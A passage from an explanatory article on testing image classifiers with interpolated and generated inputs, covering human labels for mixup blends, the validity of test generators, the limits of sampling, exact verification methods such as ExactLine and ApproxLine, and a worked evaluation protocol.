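In materials science, a test that researchers present as out-of-distribution may really measure interpolation, because training data can surround the held-out category. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024), a study of more than 700 such tests, gives the example of models that predicted structures with five or more elements after training on simpler ones. Other researchers had presented this as an emergent capability, but a five-element compound may have close relatives with four. The study warns that good scores on such tests may show only that a model interpolates well. On the tests that were really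 hard, more data or longer training helped little and sometimes made predictions worse.

### Answers from people

People can at least say what a blended image looks like. In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) showed 81 people a total of 2,070 pixel blends of CIFAR-10 images. They told participants which two classes each blend contained and asked them to estimate the share of each class and their confidence, answering as they thought other people would.

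People's typical answers followed an S-shaped curve instead of the straight line that mixup's labels follow. Confidence averaged 0.79 when one image had 90% of the weight, 0.72 at 75% and 0.63 for equal blends. Answers for some images were far from the curve. For one equal blend of a bird and a cat, the average answer was 99% bird, so a test that required a 50/50 prediction for this image would penalise a network whose prediction matched people's answers.

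In another task, 70 people looked at 11 blends of the same pair and chose the one they thought others would see as half and half. On average, their choices were close to the true midpoint. For 101 of the 249 pairs, at least one version of the task gave an answer 0.15 or more from the midpoint, but all versions agreed on such a shift for only nine pairs. Much of the variation may therefore be noise or an effect of how the task was presented.

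Eight more people labelled 100 blends without being told the classes. They put 38.3% of the probability on classes that were not in the blend. Part of that figure comes from the scoring, which gave some probability to every class that a participant had not ruled out, and only two people saw each image. Even so, the result makes it harder to interpret the error count from the mixup experiments, which counted any third class as a miss. If many people also see a frog in a blend of a cat and a dog, "frog" is a strange answer but little evidence of a malfunction. A fairer test would compare the network's rate of third-class answers with the rate among people who don't know the classes either.

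Human labels for blended images don't always make better training targets than mixup's labels. Collins and colleagues added the 2,070 blends to 7,000 ordinary images and trained networks with different labels for the blends. Calibration error on real images was 0.24 with the average human estimates, about the same as the 0.23 with mixup's labels. It fell to 0.19 when the human labels also reflected how confident people were. CIFAR-10 images are small and blurry, so people may judge blends of sharper photographs differently. This method can't be used for blended embeddings and activations, because people can't look at them and label them.

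### Labels inherited from a seed image

Test generators create test images without needing people to label them. They start from a seed image with a known label, change it slightly, and report a failure if the classifier no longer gives that label. Some make the change in a generative model's latent code. The method works only if the changed image still belongs to the seed's class.

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) checked the assumption with five generators and 220 people. They count an input as valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the classifier's domain. For example, a photograph of a car is invalid for an animal classifier, even though the classifier will still label it as an animal.

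Two of the generators use generative models. Sinvad adds a random number to one element of the latent code, and Feature Perturbations alters the activations in the generator's first layers. Both show what can happen to a label as a test input moves through the space between known examples, although neither blends two endpoints. The seeds were images of the digit 5 or of pizza. The table covers only images that the classifier supposedly got wrong, and two automated validators produced the software ratings.

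| Seed images | Generator | Valid, by software | Valid, by people | Label kept, if valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Sinvad | 97–100% | 100% | 58% |
| MNIST digits | Feature Perturbations | 90–100% | 99% | 54% |
| House numbers | Sinvad | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| House numbers | Feature Perturbations | 99–100% | 81% | 46% |
| ImageNet pizzas | Sinvad | 100% | 60% | 83% |
| ImageNet pizzas | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% |

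The 9% is the most worrying figure. Sinvad generated 100 house numbers, and in 67 cases both assessors saw a valid digit. Only about six of those were still a 5. In the rest, the image had turned into another digit, so the classifier may well have been right. A tester who trusted the inherited labels would have reported about ten times too many failures. (The pizza figures are much less certain. The two assessors agreed on only 10 of Sinvad's 20 images, so 60% means six pictures.)

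Automated validators don't solve this. Riccio and Tonella tested two, both of which are out-of-distribution detectors: they use a VAE trained on the classifier's training data and reject images that it reconstructs badly. They agreed with people 78% of the time. On ImageNet they accepted everything, including four Sinvad images that people rejected as showing no real object. They rejected nearly all the black-and-white house numbers from another generator, though people found 61% of those valid. Neither validator checks whether the label is still right, so *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024), a comparison of 15 test generators, recruited 364 people instead of using automated validators.

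One can raise the share of valid images by staying close to typical codes. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) examines truncation in StyleGAN, which replaces a code w with

mean code + ψ(w − mean code).

This is linear interpolation between the code and the average code, with ψ as the mixing weight. A small ψ gives more conventional images but less variety, and can make a generator look better than it is. At ψ = 0, every test image would be the same plausible picture, so the study kept ψ at 0.5 or above. Its validity labels came from only two people and its images were small, so the best setting for other generators is unknown.

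In interpolation tests, a label inherited from an endpoint is most trustworthy near that endpoint and least trustworthy in the middle of the path. Choosing two endpoints with the same label helps, but a decoded path between two images of a 5 can still pass through a 6. Some apparent failures may therefore be labelling errors, so testers need people to look at a sample of them before counting them.

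### What sampling misses

Even with a perfect oracle, a test that checks separate points along a path can miss a failure between them. Janiak and colleagues used 50 values along each path, and Marro and colleagues used 40 steps. Fifty evenly spaced points, including the endpoints, are 1/49 of the path apart, so a faulty stretch covering just under 2% of the path can fall between two of them. If a path has a single faulty stretch covering 1% of its length, at a random position, the 50 evenly spaced points miss it 51% of the time. Fifty points placed at random miss it 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, of the time.

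A run of successes also proves less than it seems to. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

p ≈ 3/n,

which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 tests without a failure, a rate of 1% is still plausible.

The tests have to be independent, and points on the same path are not. A hundred paths with 50 points each give 5,000 images, but if the network is right at one point, it is probably right at the next, so a bound of 3/5,000 would be far too low. Counting whole paths is safer and gives an upper bound of 3% on the share of paths with a failure that the 50 points would detect. Paths that share an endpoint aren't fully independent either.

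### Checking every point on a line

For some networks, sampling is unnecessary. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, present ExactLine, a method that computes a ReLU network's output at every point on a straight line. It relies on the fact that the output is linear until some unit switches on or off, so it only has to find the switching points. If a unit's input changes linearly from q at one end of a piece to r at the other, the unit switches at a share

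α = −q / (r − q)

of the way along, provided this is between 0 and 1.

Their example is a toy network that scores loan applications. With income in thousands of dollars, it computes

approval = ReLU(−1.7 × age + income + 3),
premium = ReLU(2 × age − 1.3 × income + 3).

Suppose someone aged 20 earns $30,000 and expects steady raises to $50,000 at age 30. Before the ReLU, the approval value rises from −1 to 2, so it crosses zero a third of the way along, at age 23⅓. The premium value falls from 4 to −2 and crosses zero at age 26⅔. Three straight pieces therefore describe the network's output at every age from 20 to 30, so sampling ages in that range would add no information.

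In a deeper network, ExactLine splits the line at the first layer's switching points, passes each piece to the next layer, and splits it again where necessary. The class scores are all linear on each final piece, so solving a linear equation gives the point where the predicted label changes, exact apart from rounding.

The amount of computation depends on the number of pieces, which can grow in proportion to dˡ for a network with l ReLU layers of d units each. However, most units never switch along a given line. On lines from a black image to a CIFAR-10 test image, Sotoudeh and Thakur found that three networks averaged about 2,600 to 14,100 pieces, excluding some outliers. The method often took only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units.

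They also applied it to a version of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. As they varied the distance to an oncoming aircraft, the network mostly advised a weak left turn, but ExactLine found a range of distances, missed by the evenly spaced samples, where it advised a strong left. Analysing many lines also revealed a region behind the aircraft where the network could advise a weak left turn towards an intruder on the left.

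ExactLine can't show whether any of this advice is wrong. A person can see that the advice in the last case is wrong without knowing the best manoeuvre, because turning towards an intruder is a bad idea. A simple rule can therefore serve as a partial oracle, which identifies some wrong answers without supplying the right ones.

The method requires piecewise linear layers, such as ReLU, max pooling and convolution. It doesn't apply to transformers, because they multiply activations together in attention and usually have smooth activation functions. Testing most language models therefore still requires sampling.

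#### Paths through a generator

A decoder turns a straight path between two latent codes into a bent path of images, and a classifier bends it further. An exact analysis has to track every bend in both networks. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) presents ApproxLine, a method that reduces the computation by giving up some precision. *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021) presents a later version called GenProve.

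Many earlier verifiers enclose the possible images in a convex set and check the whole set. This fails for a bent path because any convex set that contains both endpoint images also contains their pixel average. The verifier then has to check this average, which looks like a double exposure, even though the decoder never produces it. In Mirman and colleagues' tests on MNIST, two such methods were fast but couldn't prove anything.

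ApproxLine starts with the exact pieces of the path and replaces groups of short neighbouring pieces with boxes, which record only the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. In the next layer, the method computes the range of possible results for each box. For example, if x is between 1 and 2 and y is between 0 and 3, x − y must be between −2 and 2. Anything the method proves is true, but it can fail to prove some true statements because a box may include points that are not on the path.

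The method also tracks the share of the original path that each piece or box represents, which gives guaranteed limits on how much of the path has the right label. For example, the remaining exact pieces might have the right label for 90% of the path and the wrong one for 2%. If a box representing another 5% lies entirely on the right side of the decision boundary, and a box representing the last 3% straddles it, the label is right for at least 95% of the path and at most 98%.

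Mirman and colleagues tested this on photographs of celebrities, with a decoder of 74,128 neurons and a detector of 24,676 neurons that recognised 40 attributes, such as baldness. For 100 pairs of faces with matching attributes, they calculated upper and lower limits on how much of the path between the two faces kept each attribute. The limits were less than 0.002 apart on average, and the calculation took under 30 seconds. Exact analysis often ran out of the graphics card's 12 GB of memory. Sampling often reached the 60-second time limit before it achieved the same precision with 99.99% confidence.

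Sampling needs many images to meet that standard. If the true share is 95%, an interval 0.002 wide at that confidence requires about 720,000 random images, while an interval ten times as wide requires only about 7,200. A tester who can accept the wider interval may not need a verifier, unless the claim has to hold at every point.

Using this method, the researchers proved that 30 of the 40 attributes never changed as they gradually added a moustache to one face. They also proved that "no beard" held for between 83.522% and 83.528% of the path. These guarantees apply to the decoder and detector together, so where "no beard" fails, the proof doesn't show whether the decoder drew a beard or the detector mistook the moustache for one. The proof also treats the label at one end as correct for the whole path, as test generators do with their seeds' labels.

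The two networks together had just under 100,000 neurons, whereas ResNet-50 has about 800,000 units in its first layer alone. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) uses a related method to certify robustness along a single latent direction instead of between two chosen endpoints. Each direction must change one property of the image continuously, and unmodified generators rarely have such directions.

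A limit on how fast the output can change could provide a guarantee with less computation. *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2021) computes such limits, called Lipschitz constants, for generators. Suppose the lead of the top class over every other class can change by at most L per unit of distance along a path, and the samples are h apart. No point is more than h/2 from a sample, so if the same class leads by more than Lh/2 at every sample, it leads along the whole path. This also requires a limit for the classifier, and if the limits are loose, the samples may have to be extremely close together. The paper's limits are tight for small networks, and its method scales to VAEs and DCGANs.

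### A worked protocol

To test a small CIFAR-10 classifier on interpolated inputs, a team could draw 300 random pairs of training images from the same class and 300 from different classes, using each image only once so that the pairs are independent. The team should keep only pairs in which the network classifies both images correctly and report how many it discarded. It should then repeat the test with unseen images, since Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found that lines with several label changes were more common between unseen images than between training images.

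The path between two training points should match the intended use. For a system trained with mixup, that is the straight line between the two images' pixel values. For blends of latent codes, the path should keep the codes at a typical length, and the team should have people check a sample of the decoded images. If the classifier uses only ReLU units and other piecewise linear layers, ExactLine can check every point on each pixel line. Otherwise, testing 200 evenly spaced points will catch any faulty stretch longer than about 0.5% of the path.

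Each blend needs a control, because a network may fail on it simply for being faint or far from real data. Let m be the blend and a the endpoint with more weight. The team splits m into a part that points along a and a remainder r perpendicular to a, then replaces r with random noise of the same length, also perpendicular to a:

control = (m·a / |a|²) a + |r| u,

where u is a random vector of length 1 perpendicular to a. The control has exactly the same length as the blend and is exactly as far from a. For example, if a and b are perpendicular and have length 10, their midpoint is 0.5a + 0.5b. The control is 0.5a plus noise of length 5, and both have length 7.1.

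If the classifier predicts "frog" as often for the controls as for blends of cats and dogs, the second image probably isn't causing the error. Some networks are especially sensitive to pixel noise, which looks like static, so a second control could build u from an image with its blocks shuffled. The same formula works for embeddings. If Llama 3 also outputs "yes" to "Are ___ a fruit?" when the blank is a mixture of "apples" and noise, then "bananas" contributes little to its "yes" for the mixture of "apples" and "bananas".

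The team should report three separate scores:

- **Correctness.** For same-class pairs, this is the share of paths on which the label ever changes. For different-class pairs, the team can compare the predictions with human labels for the same blends, collected from people who don't know the classes.
- **Uncertainty.** The team should measure the entropy of the predictions at each mixing weight and check whether it is highest where people are least confident. AUROC can show how well the network's uncertainty separates blends from new photographs, provided the team has decided that blends ought to count as unfamiliar.
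- **Smoothness.** Useful measures are the number of label changes and the steepest change divided by the total range, or the steepest change alone where the output is nearly the same at both ends. For a generator, perceptual path length plays a similar role.

Averaging these scores would hide failures. For example, a classifier that labeled every input "cat" with complete confidence would be perfectly smooth and would be correct between any two cat examples, even though it mislabeled every input that wasn't a cat.

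Finally, the team should train the classifier at least five times from different random seeds and test every copy on the same pairs. Suppose the label changes on 4%, 6%, 5%, 9% and 6% of the same-class paths. The mean is 6%, but with only five runs the 95% interval for the average over seeds is about 3.7% to 8.3%. A drop from 6% to 5% in a single training run would therefore not be evidence of an improvement. The team should also record how often the copies agree on the label of the same blend, because where they disagree, the result from one copy is a poor guide to the result from another.
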